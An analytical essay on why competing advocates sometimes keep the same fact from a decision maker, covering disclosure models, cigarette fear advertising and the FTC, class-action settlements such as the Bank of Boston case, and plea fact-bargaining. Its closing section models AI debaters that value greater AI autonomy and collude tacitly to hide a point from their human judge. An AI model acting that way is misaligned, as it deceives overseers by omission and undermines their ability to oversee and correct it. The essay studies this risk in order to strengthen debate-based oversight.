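Sometimes several advocates want the decision maker to know something, but each would rather have someone else pay for it. Suppose three ward-cabinet makers are competing against a robot maker to sell to a hospital. A study showing how often the robots break down would cost $30,000 and be worth $20,000 to each cabinet maker. Together they would gain twice what the study costs, but none will spend $30,000 to gain $20,000, so the hospital never sees the study.

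The cost of presenting evidence can also make opponents disclose less, even though neither wants to help the other. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models advocates who may or may not have evidence and who incur a cost if they present it. When an advocate says nothing, the decision maker can't tell whether the advocate has no evidence or is withholding it.

In one example, the decision-maker initially considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. Each advocate has evidence 80 percent of the time. In three out of ten of those cases the evidence settles the question, and in the rest it would make her only 70 percent sure of one answer. An advocate's gain is proportional to how far her belief moves toward the answer it favors, and the burden of presenting evidence cancels out the gain from a shift of 36 percentage points.

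If a listener hears only an advocate for "yes", in the best equilibrium the advocate presents both its conclusive and its weaker evidence. When she also hears an advocate for "no", each presents only conclusive evidence. Both are silent 76 percent of the time, which leaves her belief unchanged. Her average squared error is 0.25 if she hears nobody, 0.1864 with one advocate, and 0.19 with two opposed advocates. Adding the second advocate therefore makes her slightly less accurate, contrary to the usual assumption that an opponent can only help.

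An advocate with weak but favourable evidence spends resources to present it because the decision maker might otherwise assume the advocate is hiding something worse. If somebody else may also speak, the advocate expects that person's evidence, on average, to bring the decision maker closer to what the advocate already knows. Silence then harms the advocate less, so it has less reason to spend resources on speaking. Kartik and colleagues stress that this is not free-riding, since it happens between advocates who want opposite answers.

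When hiding evidence costs more than presenting it, each additional advocate leads the others to disclose more rather than less. Fines can raise the cost of hiding evidence. In 2015, for example, a US regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

Opponents may hold back evidence even when presenting it takes no effort or money, if any evidence they have is the same evidence. A judge who hears nothing from a lone prosecutor suspects that the prosecutor has found something that helps the defence. If a defence lawyer is also silent, the judge must consider that the defence may instead be hiding something the prosecutor never found. Each side's silence then looks less suspicious. Kartik and colleagues prove that each side discloses less in this situation than it would alone, although each still presents the evidence that helps it most.

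People who sincerely want the truth can also leave the work to each other. In Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, two debaters each hold a view on several yes-or-no propositions. An argument rules out some combinations of views. A debater whose own combination falls moves to whichever remaining one requires the fewest changes of mind. Each debater's payoff is

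u = w·v − d,

where v is the number of true beliefs it holds at the end, d is the number of times it changed its mind about a proposition, and w is how much it cares about truth. The ideal partner would clear away the false positions one by one and leave the debater undisturbed until the end, when it could move straight to the truth. Since both debaters want such a partner, both may choose more cautious arguments than would be best for the pair.

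Caring more about the truth does not reliably solve this. Handfield and colleagues find that raising w, the weight their debaters give to truth, can lead to an equilibrium where the pair holds fewer true beliefs. Unlike the hospital's advisers, these debaters have no stake in which answer is right. They still leave false beliefs uncorrected, because examining a question is uncomfortable for whoever has to revise a belief.

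### A question with no place for the point

The hospital director asked her advisers to debate the robot against the cabinets. Suppose each has ten minutes, and she scores every remark by how far it moves her from one plan towards the other. An adviser gains points for finding a mistake in the rival's costings but none for pointing out that both plans end the sign-off, because that counts equally against each. Even an adviser who didn't mind if she rejected both plans would spend the ten minutes on the costings.

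The wording of the question also determines who has a reason to take part. American cigarette makers normally argued about which cigarette to smoke. In the mid-1920s the American Tobacco Company began to advertise its leading brand with the slogan "Reach for a Lucky instead of a sweet", which made the choice one between cigarettes and candy. This gave candy makers a reason to talk about smoking, and they handed out brochures against it. American Tobacco replied that Americans ate too many fattening sweets, and the candy makers answered with an advertisement warning that a cigarette would "poison with nicotine every organ of your body". Calfee (1985), who wrote *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* while an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, thinks the public learned something useful about both products.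 He believes the FTC eventually arranged a truce.

### Trading one silence for another

Candy and cigarette makers could make a truce because each had something damaging to say about the other. Rivals in that position can each agree to stay silent if the other does. Suppose the robot adviser knows of a serious flaw in the cabinets, and the cabinet adviser knows of one in the robot. If both keep quiet, each has a 50 percent chance of winning the contract. If only one speaks, its chance rises to 80 percent and the other's falls to 10. If both speak, the director is likely to reject both plans, and each has a 30 percent chance.

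In a single contest, each adviser does better by exposing the other, whatever the other does. So both speak, and the director learns about both flaws. If the advisers could make a binding deal, they would agree to keep quiet, because that would raise each one's chance of winning from 30 to 50 percent. The director would be worse off, but she isn't a party to the deal.

They may not need a deal if they expect to meet again. Suppose each adviser keeps quiet as long as the other does, and after any breach always speaks. Let δ be the probability that another contest follows the present one. An adviser that breaks the silence gets 0.8 once and 0.3 in every later contest, while an adviser that keeps it gets 0.5 each time. Keeping quiet is at least as good if

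0.5 ≥ 0.8(1 − δ) + 0.3δ,

which holds when δ is 0.6 or more. Two suppliers who regularly bid for the same hospitals could easily pass that threshold without exchanging a word.

*Choosing not to compete* reports something like this among sellers in a laboratory experiment. Participants playing firms chose both a price and a way of presenting their product. They kept their presentations different from one another, which made the products hard to compare and kept prices high. Only cooperation fitted this pattern, and the firms maintained it by threatening tough competition against any firm that made its product easy to compare. The pattern did not fit firms that respond as profitably as they can to each other's latest choices, copy the most successful firm or gradually learn the best strategy. The participants were hiding a comparison between their products. A flaw common to all the products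 might be easier to keep quiet about, since no firm would gain much by revealing it.

In a lawsuit, the parties can bargain over what to disclose more openly, and may end by asking the court for the same ruling.

### Cigarette makers who frightened their own customers

The six firms that sold nearly all the cigarettes in the United States from the 1930s onwards should have found it easy to stay silent about the harms of smoking, since they all had the same fact to hide. Economists have often used the industry as an example of a market that leaves its customers uninformed. They reasoned that no seller would dispute a rival's false claim that smoking was harmless, because it would have to admit that its own cigarettes were harmful too.

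Calfee's history shows that cigarette sellers talked about health constantly. Before 1950, when most people worried about coughs and sore throats rather than cancer, Chesterfield advertised "Not a cough in a carload" and Old Gold asked "Why risk sore throats?" Each advertisement promised relief from a problem the reader might not have been thinking about. Between 1950 and 1953, careful studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and a laboratory experiment produced cancer in animals using tar from cigarette smoke. The advertising then became more alarming. Lorillard, with about 6 percent of the market, introduced the filter cigarette Kent in 1952 and promised smokers "real health protection". Philip Morris, with 9 percent, told them that its brand "takes the fear out of smoking".

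Calfee explains this by comparing what a firm gains from a frightening campaign with what it loses. Suppose the campaign drives away 6 of every 100 sales in the industry and wins the advertiser 2 sales from its rivals. A firm with 6 percent of the market loses only about 0.4 of a sale through the general decline, so it runs the campaign, but a firm with 40 percent loses 2.4, more than it gains, so it does not. Actual advertising followed this pattern. The two largest firms, American Tobacco and R. J. Reynolds, together had 59 percent of the market in 1952 and avoided fear advertising, while all four smaller firms used it. Philip Morris once tried a milder approach but went back to fear advertising after its sales faltered.

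The campaigns worked because a small firm could claim that its own cigarettes were less harmful. The hospital's advisers can't make a similar claim about their plans as long as both remove the pharmacist completely. If the cabinet plan kept the sign-off for the most dangerous drugs, its adviser would have a good reason to raise the subject.

Teaching smokers about a new danger would have been expensive for a single cigarette firm, and its competitors could have used the lesson for free. Calfee therefore expects advertisers to exploit what people already know or suspect. Cigarette firms talked about coughs, which smokers had already noticed in themselves, and began to sell protection from something worse only after researchers and journalists had publicised the cancer studies.

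Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8 percent in 1953 and by 6.1 percent in 1954, the steepest two-year drop on record up to 1970. Some of this must have been due to the cancer news. Calfee argues that the fear advertising made the drop much worse, since more convincing medical reports in 1957 and from 1962 to 1964 had weaker effects on sales. Trade journalists at the time also blamed the advertising. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* finds that the fear advertising also lowered the companies' stock market value, whereas the US Surgeon General's famous 1964 report on smoking had no significant effect.

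Smokers still did not get the truth. Chesterfield advertised a report that smoking its cigarettes did not harm the nose, throat or "accessory organs". Kent's filter removed a great deal of tar at first, but in 1955 testers measured six times as much tar from the brand as in 1952. By 1957 filter cigarettes were hardly better than plain ones. In competing with one another, cigarette makers told the public that smoking was something to fear and then offered a false remedy, but none advised smokers to quit, since none could profit from that.

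The frightening advertisements disappeared within about a year. In *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986), Calfee attributes this mostly to his own agency, the FTC. In September 1954 the FTC told manufacturers that it would enforce new guidelines against health claims without scientific proof, including any mention of throats, lungs or doctors. By the time it formally issued the guidelines a year later, nearly all cigarette advertising already complied. Calfee argues that the rules took away small firms' best means of competing with large ones. Sales recovered strongly in 1955.

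Solow (2001), in *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, disagrees. He concludes from industry documents and an analysis of the advertisements that collusion among the companies, not the FTC, ended the campaigns. The companies were undoubtedly talking to each other. *Conspiring to Fight Science* recounts that the heads of almost every major cigarette company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on December 14, 1953, and agreed to fight the medical evidence together through public relations. That was not an agreement about each other's advertisements, but the timing supports Solow. By Calfee's own account, the trade press noticed a sharp fall in fear advertising in the summer of 1954, before the FTC approached the companies.

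Later events fit Calfee's view better. In 1957 new reports revealed how poor the filters were, and the smaller firms began to advertise low tar and nicotine, relying on figures published by magazines. By the end of 1959, average machine-measured tar and nicotine levels had fallen by nearly 40 percent. If the companies had colluded successfully in 1954, their agreement was too weak to prevent this. The FTC then negotiated privately with all six firms, and early in 1960 it announced a "voluntary" ban on tar and nicotine claims. After that, cigarettes almost stopped improving.

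Most likely, the companies could start a silence on their own but needed the government to maintain it. In 1966 the FTC allowed tar and nicotine claims again. The industry's own advertising code still prohibited them, and its administrators objected vigorously. Two of the smaller firms soon left the code and went back to advertising how little tar their cigarettes contained.

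## Settlements and plea bargains, where both sides want the same ruling

Parties to a lawsuit can settle and ask a judge to make their agreement binding, which the cigarette companies could not do with their truce. Both sides then want her to approve the agreement, and any fact that might make her refuse hurts them both. In American courts this happens routinely in class actions, where one lawsuit settles the claims of thousands of people, and in criminal cases that end in a plea agreement. In both kinds of case, the law requires the judge to look beyond the agreement itself, but usually only the people who made it are there to help her.

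### Class counsel and the company they sued

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, such as all the customers a bank has overcharged. Class counsel, the lawyers who run the case, never meet most of the people they represent. Rubenstein (2006), in *The Fairness Hearing*, describes two ways they can abuse the freedom this gives them. They can bring a worthless case and take a fee for ending it, or settle a good case for too little money.

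Suppose a good class action would bring in $50 million at trial, on average. Class counsel would get a quarter of that but spend $8 million on the trial, leaving them $4.5 million. If they settle now for $20 million, they get $5 million and spend nothing more. The company saves $30 million and its own trial costs. The class receives $15 million instead of $37.5 million. If it has 500,000 members, each loses $45, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

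Until the two sides agree to settle, each has good reason to expose the other's weak points. After that, class counsel have to persuade the judge that their own case was risky, and the company's lawyers have to persuade her that the company might have lost badly. Rubenstein calls these "bizarro-world incentives".

A class-action settlement takes away the claims of people who never agreed to it, so Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge to hold a hearing and find the deal "fair, reasonable, and adequate" before it binds them. Since 2018, the judge has had to consider whether the class was adequately represented, whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length, whether the deal treats class members equitably relative to each other, and whether the relief is adequate given the costs and risks of a trial and class counsel's proposed fee. *A Rule Change Is, After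 All, a Rule Change* argues that these criteria do more than restate what courts already did.

The judge has few neutral sources of information about the settlement. Usually nobody neutral watched the negotiations except perhaps a mediator, who has to keep them confidential. She cannot hold a full trial to learn what the claims were worth, because the settlement is meant to avoid one. Rubenstein adds that she may have her own reasons to approve, since a settlement clears a case from her docket and she may have helped to broker it. In *Thomas Riva v. Pella Corporation* (2014), a federal appeals court acknowledged that a judge is "at a disadvantage" when both adversaries urge her to approve. Some judges then rely on class counsel's own opinion that the deal is fair. In *Judges! Stop Deferring to Class-Action Lawyers*, Wolfman calls this a legal error.

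### The Bank of Boston settlement

In 1991 Carl and Deborah Hoffman sued the Bank of Boston's mortgage business in an Alabama state court on behalf of more than 300,000 homeowners. Each homeowner paid into an escrow account, from which the bank paid property taxes and insurance. The bank was making them keep more in these accounts than their mortgages allowed. They would have got the money back when they paid off their loans, so they had lost only the use of it in the meantime.

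The court ruled against the bank in October 1993, and the two sides settled a few weeks later. The bank agreed to hold less in future, release some of the excess, and pay each current borrower $8.76 and each past borrower $1.78 in back interest. *State of Vermont v. Homeside Lending, Inc. and BankBoston Corporation*, a 2003 decision of the Vermont Supreme Court, describes what followed.

Class counsel asked for a third of the "economic benefit" to the class, and they counted the released escrow money as part of that benefit. The court awarded 28 percent. By the bank's estimate, the new method would release 19 percent of the money in the accounts on average. The court therefore let class counsel take 28 percent of 19 percent, or about 5.3 percent, of the balance in every account, whether or not that particular account held any excess. Four borrowers with $1,000 each in escrow would have fared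 like this:

| Excess money in a $1,000 account | 28 percent of that borrower's excess | Fee under the court's formula |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $53 |
| $50 | $14 | $53 |
| $190 | $53 | $53 |
| $400 | $112 | $53 |

The borrower with $50 of excess paid more than the amount released to her. Even the average borrower, with $190, paid $53 to get her own money back early. At 5 percent interest, having that money early was worth $9.50 a year to her, so even with $8.76 in back interest, she would have needed nearly five years to break even.

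Dexter Kamilewicz, a class member from Maine, received $2.19 in back interest and lost $91.33 to the lawyers. Although his side won, he ended up $89.14 worse off. Judge Terence Evans described his case at the start of the federal appeals court's 1996 opinion in *Kamilewicz v. Bank of Boston*. At 5.3 percent, the charge corresponds to an account balance of about $1,700. Class counsel collected at least $8 million. Before the class was certified, the bank had offered to release some of the money and pay class counsel $500,000 itself.

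The bank could have explained all this to the Alabama court. While still fighting the lawsuit, it had argued that the relief the plaintiffs wanted would benefit class members unequally. By the time of the hearing, it had signed a "clear sailing" clause, a promise not to oppose class counsel's fee. The fee would come out of the homeowners' accounts, so the bank had none of its own money at stake and said nothing during the discussion. The Vermont judges thought that a defendant seldom makes such a promise without getting something in return, and that the class usually pays for it.

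Accounts differ on whether the bank objected to the notice to class members. According to Quimbee's *Kamilewicz v. Bank of Boston Corporation*, a summary for law students, the bank objected that the notice did not warn them that they might lose money. The Vermont court found that nobody had contested the notice and that both sides had proposed it together. If Quimbee is right, the bank knew of this risk and still kept its promise about the fee.

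The homeowners were in no position to speak for themselves. The notice would have led an ordinary reader to think that the lawyers might take up to a third of whatever he gained. Class counsel told the same thing to the thousands of people who phoned with questions. About 1,500 people left the class, but none is on record as having left because they feared the fee. About 200 said they would object at the hearing, but none did. The Hoffmans, whose job was to look after the others' interests, stood to receive $2,500 each for their work if the court approved the settlement, compared with about $105 in released escrow money.

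One opponent, a lawyer from the Florida attorney general's office, argued that the fee was too high. He did not challenge the notice, and he could not show what any particular homeowner would pay, because the bank had not yet calculated it. Class counsel had an accountant testify that using $100 of released escrow money to pay down a mortgage would save a homeowner $545 over twenty years. Class members learned of the charges only after the money had been deducted.

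The federal courts dismissed Kamilewicz's lawsuit because lower federal courts may not review state judgments, and in 1996 the appeals court voted six to five against rehearing it. Judge Frank Easterbrook, dissenting, wrote that the notice had "pulled the wool over the state judge's eyes". Class counsel sued the Kamilewicz plaintiffs and their lawyers for malicious prosecution, but the Alabama Supreme Court stopped them. In 2003 the Vermont court held that the settlement did not bind the roughly 900 class members in Vermont, where the law already required banks to pay interest on escrow accounts.

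### Who is left to object

The Bank of Boston case was extreme, but settlement hearings are usually almost empty. Rubenstein cites a finding by the law professors Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller that fewer than 1 percent of class members leave a class at settlement and only about 1 percent object. In later research on settlements from 1993 to 2008, Eisenberg and Miller found that courts granted the fee class counsel requested in more than 70 percent of cases, and awarded 68 percent of the request on average in the rest. The presence of objectors made no significant difference. This finding may understate what objectors achieve, since they probably pick cases where the fee is already hard to defend, and some improve other terms of the deal.

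Rubenstein says that judges seldom reject a settlement outright, though he gives no rate. They can do so without help when the problem is visible in the documents. In *Trombley v. Bank of America Corporation*, notices went to 393,792 people, of whom one objected and 3,591 made successful claims. The judge still refused approval in May 2012, because the lawyers' fee was unreasonable compared with what the class would get. In *Vought v. Bank of America*, a 2012 case in the Central District of Illinois, the judge was suspicious of a deal in which claims came to $38,600 and class counsel would receive $2 million. Both judges could compare two totals. The judge in Alabama could not make that comparison, because class counsel had supplied the figure for the benefit and nobody had calculated the loss.

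Few people make a living by raising good objections to settlements. In one settlement Rubenstein lists, class counsel received $16.5 million and the objector's lawyer about $59,000. In another, they received $4.5 million and $50,000. The objector's fee also comes out of the settlement, so a lawyer who gets a few terms improved is paid, while one who shows that the whole deal is bad and defeats it gets nothing. Lawyers therefore have the least financial incentive to oppose the worst settlements. Campaigning groups object to some settlements for reasons other than fees, but by 2000 Public Citizen, one of the most active, had appeared in only 36 settlement hearings in fifteen years. Since 2005 a company that settles a federal class action has had to notify state and federal officials, but they don't have to act on the notice.

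Some lawyers profit by objecting to a settlement, losing, appealing, and then offering to drop the appeal for a payment. If an appeal holds up a $5 million fee for a year, the delay costs class counsel $250,000 at 5 percent interest, so they might sensibly pay $100,000 to end an appeal that has no chance. In 2020 the federal appeals judge David Hamilton called this "objector blackmail" and described it as a recurring problem. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Thoughts on "professional objectors"*, argues that the practice hurts class members, because class counsel allow for the payments when they negotiate their fee, and because judges who have dismissed many poor objections become quicker to approve bad settlements. The institute, an advocacy group, concedes that these lawyers sometimes object to bad settlements and win.

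It is uncertain how common the practice is. Leary (2013), writing for the research arm of the federal courts, found 171 appeals by objectors against 69 settlements in three federal appeals courts, in cases filed from 2008 onwards. These made up under 1 percent of all appeals in each court. But the count leaves out cases where a lawyer took a payment before appealing.

An objector who has found a real flaw in a settlement can be paid to drop the objection as easily as one with a weak complaint. Once paid, the objector shares the two sides' interest in keeping the flaw from the judge. Since 2018, Rule 23 has required a judge to approve any payment to someone for dropping or forgoing an objection. Cabraser and Steinman (2020) discuss which payments a judge ought to allow.

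### Rubenstein's appointed opponent

Rubenstein proposes that when two sides submit a settlement, the judge appoint a lawyer from a list to argue against it, as the Catholic Church once appointed a devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint. The lawyer would be paid from public funds or from the settlement, whether or not the deal went through, and so would not share the ordinary objector's interest in preserving it.

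In Rubenstein's more detailed version, the devil's advocate first studies the claims and decides whether the settlement is too small or too large. If she thinks it is too small, she argues that the class had a strong case, and the company's lawyers respond by pointing out its weaknesses. If she thinks it is too large, she attacks the claims and class counsel defend them. Either way, the lawyers who respond to her are again arguing the side they were hired to argue. Rubenstein also considers a private alternative, in which the settling parties deposit money with the court to pay any objector who raises a reasonable concern, even one that defeats the settlement.

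He acknowledges drawbacks. The devil's advocate's fee would be small compared with most settlements, but everyone would have to spend time answering her objections. She would have to make bad arguments against fair settlements, and a judge who hears an objection to every settlement may stop listening. The court could let her withdraw after filing a list of anything that might support an objection, but then the judge would have to study the list.

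An appointed opponent might have helped in Alabama. A lawyer whose only job was to attack the settlement would probably have asked what the formula would do to a few real accounts, and the bank could have told her. But the lawyer from Florida, who was already there and opposed the fee, missed its worst effects. An appointed opponent would need access to the bank's records as well as a reason to ask for them.

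Rubenstein does not expect a devil's advocate to find out how the two sides negotiated, either. He would give that job to a court investigator, modeled on the probation officer who helps a judge decide a sentence. Federal plea bargains offer some evidence of how much a probation officer can uncover when both sides have agreed to leave something out.

### Leaving facts out of a guilty plea

Since November 1987, federal judges have sentenced offenders under guidelines that turn facts about the crime and the offender's record into a recommended range of months. The guidelines count many facts that never appear in the charges. Suppose a man with a minor record sells cocaine with a pistol in his belt, and the pistol raises his range from 33–41 months to 41–51. He offers to plead guilty if the prosecutor leaves out the pistol. She agrees because the plea guarantees a conviction without a trial.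 Their written agreement describes only the sale, and neither side mentions the pistol at sentencing.

In fact bargaining, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer agree on which facts to present to the judge. Nobody needs to say anything false, but the judge sentences the defendant for a somewhat different crime from the one he committed. Charge bargaining, in which the prosecutor drops or reduces a charge, at least leaves a trace in the court record.

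The presentence report should prevent this. A probation officer, who works for the court, investigates the crime and the defendant's background, calculates the guideline range and reports to the judge. The parties' version of the facts does not bind the officer or the judge, so an officer who learns of the pistol can include it in the report even though the parties left it out.

First she has to learn about the pistol. She has no detectives, and she starts work after the investigation is over. She can interview the defendant, but his lawyer is unlikely to encourage him to mention it. For the facts of the crime, she relies heavily on the prosecutor's file and the agents who made the arrest. She will find the pistol if the file includes the agents' original report, but if the prosecutor sends a summary that leaves it out, she may have no reason to be suspicious. If she does report the pistol,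 both lawyers can tell the judge that the evidence is thin, and nobody will be there to argue the opposite.

In *Negotiated Pleas Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, Schulhofer and Nagel (1989) studied the guidelines' first fifteen months by interviewing prosecutors in four jurisdictions, not chosen at random. The lawyers complied with the guidelines in most cases. In what Schulhofer and Nagel call an identifiable minority, the lawyers circumvented the guidelines by bargaining over charges, facts, particular guideline factors, or the date of the crime, which could determine whether the guidelines applied. The study gives no exact figure for that minority. A 2025 Criminal Legal News article cites research from before 2005 in which the parties circumvented the guidelines in 20 to 30 percent of cases.

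These figures cover every kind of evasion, so the share due to fact bargaining alone must be smaller. They are also uncertain, because researchers cannot use the record to count facts that both lawyers kept out of it, and so depend on what lawyers are willing to tell them. Prosecutors have some reason to play down a practice that contradicts official policy. Still, the evasion occurred even though the system already had presentence reports, which suggests that the officers were missing much of it or that judges were allowing it.

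The guidelines have been only advisory since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005), so lawyers who think a range too harsh can openly ask the judge to go below it. That should make hiding facts less attractive, but lawyers still have reason to do it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Negotiating Federal Plea Agreements*, a practitioner's paper from 2010, reports that judges used their discretion under *Booker* to go below the range in fewer than 16 percent of cases in 2009, and that the guidelines remained a core issue in plea talks. Criminal Legal News cites a 2019 study by the law professor Thea Johnson, who found that "fictional pleas" and "hidden departures" from the guidelines were common in federal courts.

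### Good reasons to keep quiet

Both sides can have good reasons to agree without meaning to keep anything from the judge. Trials are slow and expensive, and a class that refuses a modest settlement may end up with nothing. In *The Public Value of Settlement*, Issacharoff cites an appeals court's view that there is a "strong judicial policy that favors settlements", particularly in complex class actions. A judge who insisted on hearing everything that either side could have said would be holding the trial the parties settled to avoid.

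Prosecutors can have good reasons too. The only witness to the pistol may be an informant whose name would get out, or the evidence may be weak. If a trial has a four-in-five chance of ending in a 46-month sentence and otherwise ends in acquittal, the average outcome is about 37 months, so a prosecutor who settles for 37 gives up nothing on average. She may also believe that ten more months would be unjust, and she knows the case better than the people who wrote the guidelines.

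But most of these are reasons for a lower sentence, and the prosecutor could give them to the judge. She could do so under Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 11(c)(1)(C), which lets the two sides agree on a particular sentence or range, subject to the judge's approval. Gleeson defends these sentence bargains as the best tool between not prosecuting and seeking the harshest sentence available, and notes that since 1974 the rule has required the parties to disclose them in full when the defendant pleads guilty. The prosecutor could describe the pistol, explain why she doubts she can prove it, and propose 37 months. The informant is a harder case, since even a careful explanation might reveal who he is.

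If the parties are open, they risk the judge refusing the bargain, which is enough to explain why some prefer to leave the pistol out. Two lawyers can also announce an agreed sentence and still describe the crime selectively.

Their silence also misleads people outside the courtroom. The Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, revises them partly based on the sentences that judges report. Criminal Legal News points out that open departures from a guideline would signal to the Commission or Congress that something may be wrong with it. But if lawyers who think the penalty for carrying a pistol is too harsh leave the pistols out of their agreements, the Commission sees only ordinary drug sales with ordinary sentences and has no reason to reconsider the penalty.

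## AI advisers that share an interest in greater autonomy

Two AI systems in a debate compete to win because the judge rewards only one of them, but the decision may affect other things they care about. If both would like AI systems to have more autonomy, they may keep quiet about the same point while competing hard on all the others. Opposing lawyers come to share an interest when they settle a case, because both then want the judge to approve the deal, but debating AI systems may share one even though they cannot settle.

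### Adding autonomy to the payoff

Suppose the robot adviser and the cabinet adviser debate in front of the hospital director. Let r be +1 if the robot adviser wins and −1 if the cabinet adviser wins. Let g be 1 if the outcome extends AI autonomy and 0 if it doesn't, and let λ be how much each adviser cares about autonomy compared with winning. Their payoffs are:

robot adviser: r + λg

cabinet adviser: −r + λg

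The debate rewards cancel out, so the two advisers' payoffs add up to 2λg. If λ is 0, the total is always 0 and the advisers' interests are completely opposed. If λ is above 0, both advisers gain when AI autonomy grows. At λ = 1, an adviser values that growth as much as going from an even chance of winning the debate to a certain win.

In a variant of the hospital case, the ward cabinets would work just as well with the pharmacist's sign-off, but the central robot would work less well with it. The director has never thought about this difference. If nobody mentions it, the cabinets have a 30 percent chance of being chosen, and she will let the software approve every order under either plan. If the cabinet adviser mentions it, that chance rises to 60 percent, but she will keep the sign-off if she chooses the cabinets. AI autonomy then grows only if she chooses the robot, so the chance that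 it grows falls from 100 percent to 40 percent.

The cabinet adviser's expected debate reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 if it stays silent, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 if it speaks. Speaking therefore raises that reward by 0.6, but the adviser also loses 0.6λ.

| λ | Payoff from silence | Payoff from speaking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | Speak |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Speak |
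| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Stay silent |

If λ exceeds 1, the adviser would rather accept a probable loss in the debate than win with this argument. The robot adviser never wants to mention the sign-off, because doing so would hurt both its chance of winning and its interest in greater autonomy.

In general, if speaking raises an adviser's chance of winning by Δp and lowers the chance of greater autonomy by Δg, the adviser stays silent when

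λΔg > 2Δp.

Even a weak interest in autonomy can lead an adviser to leave out a point that would help it only slightly in the debate. If mentioning the sign-off raised the cabinets' chance only from 30 to 35 percent, the chance of greater autonomy would fall to 65 percent, and the adviser would stay quiet for any λ above about 0.29. A larger debate reward makes the adviser more willing to speak. If the reward were five times as large, the adviser in the table would speak unless λ exceeded 5.

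In the original hospital case, both plans end the sign-off, so mentioning this doesn't help either adviser win. No prize for winning, however large, would give even an adviser with λ = 0, who cares only about winning, a reason to speak. If the director could also reject both plans after the debate, an adviser with any λ above 0 would have a reason to keep quiet. She could pay a bonus for the information, but it would have to be larger than the bonus for advisers who care only about winning, to make up for the lost autonomy.

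Developers use reward during training to strengthen whatever behaviour earned it, so an AI system does not collect reward as a lawyer collects a fee. Training on many debates in which mentioning the sign-off would win should therefore weaken an adviser's habit of withholding it, and might in effect reduce λ. Debates in which mentioning the sign-off wins nothing would not have this effect, because the adviser earns the same reward whether or not it mentions it.

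### What the original debate proposal can answer

The original debate proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), suggests telling the judge to pick the agent that made the most useful true statement. Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning, which amounts to assuming λ is 0.

Under that assumption, the proposal handles the hospital's problem well, because the agents choose what to argue for and may even give the same answer. In one example, somebody asks where to go on holiday and an agent called Alice suggests Alaska. Her opponent, Bob, wins if he can name a place the judge would like better, so Alice does best to start with the best destination. If the director asked how to reorganise the pharmacy, instead of which of two plans to adopt, an agent that cared only about winning would propose a plan that kept the sign-off, because the director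 would prefer that to any plan without it.

The agent would have to propose keeping the pharmacist at the start. If it opened with the robot, it could not win by switching later, because a debate of this kind follows a single line of argument, and an agent that changes its answer halfway through loses. For example, if Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, even if Hawaii is the best of the three.

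Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give a scoring rule that shows what happens when λ is above 0. Two debaters give numerical answers, a₁ and a₂, then reveal evidence until the judge reaches a final belief, b. One debater scores

|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the other gets the same score with the sign reversed. A debater thus does well if the judge ends up closer to its answer than to its rival's. Whenever the judge's belief shifts, one debater gains and the other loses, unless the shift makes no difference to either.

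Suppose the director asks how likely the software is to catch a dangerous prescription without a pharmacist. She starts out believing 90 percent, but the full evidence supports only 50. If both debaters answer 90 percent, both score 0 whatever she ends up believing. If one instead answers 50 percent and shows her the evidence, it scores 0.4. With λ = 0, either debater therefore gains by breaking the agreement on 90 percent. But if a director who believes 50 percent would keep the pharmacist, the debater that convinces her gains 0.4 and loses λ. With λ above 0.4, both debaters do better by staying at 90 percent.

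Kovařík and Carey warn that without zero-sum rewards, debaters may adopt an attitude of "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Their examples are reward schemes a designer might choose, such as rewarding both debaters when both answers seem good. A shared interest in autonomy would have the same effect, even if no designer chose it.

Other features of the 2018 proposal depend on λ being 0. Irving and colleagues let agents remember earlier debates, and argue that this does not change the best strategy because the game is zero-sum. If the agents share an interest in autonomy, the game is no longer zero-sum, and two agents that expect to meet often could each stay silent as long as the other does, as two regular bidders for hospital contracts can. Irving and colleagues also suggest using one trained network for both sides, so that neither debater is stronger. Two copies of the same network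 would have the same λ, so the judge could not hope that one was indifferent to autonomy if the other was not.

One option is to let each agent see the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. This could make deliberate lies trivial to discover. But an agent that saw its rival deliberately leaving out the option of human sign-off would have no reason to report it if it also wanted that option left out.

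Irving and colleagues reject the idea of rewarding both agents for honesty because nobody has a definition of honesty to score them by, so the agents could collude on statements that are consistent but false. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of language models that looked for errors in AI-written answers under three instructions. Models told to win made overconfident claims and misrepresented the task. Models told to reach agreement dropped useful disagreements, and a stronger model sometimes gave up its own correct view. Models told to help the judge by supplying missing evidence did best.

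That result favours cooperation over rivalry when the debaters have nothing to hide. But in the theory behind the third instruction, a statement counts as helpful only if it informs the judge about the question she asked. Knowing about the loss of the sign-off doesn't help her decide whether the robot is better than the cabinets.

### What experiments with two fixed answers cannot test

Irving and colleagues tested their method on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs had access to the whole picture, while the judge, an image classifier, received only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. When the programs revealed six pixels in total, the judge rated the correct digit above the wrong one on 88.9 percent of pictures. When given six random pixels instead, it identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly.

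The New York debates about science-fiction stories had the same structure. Michael and colleagues kept the pairs of answers when they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. They found no difference between two GPT-4 debaters and a single GPT-4 adviser, perhaps because the model was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

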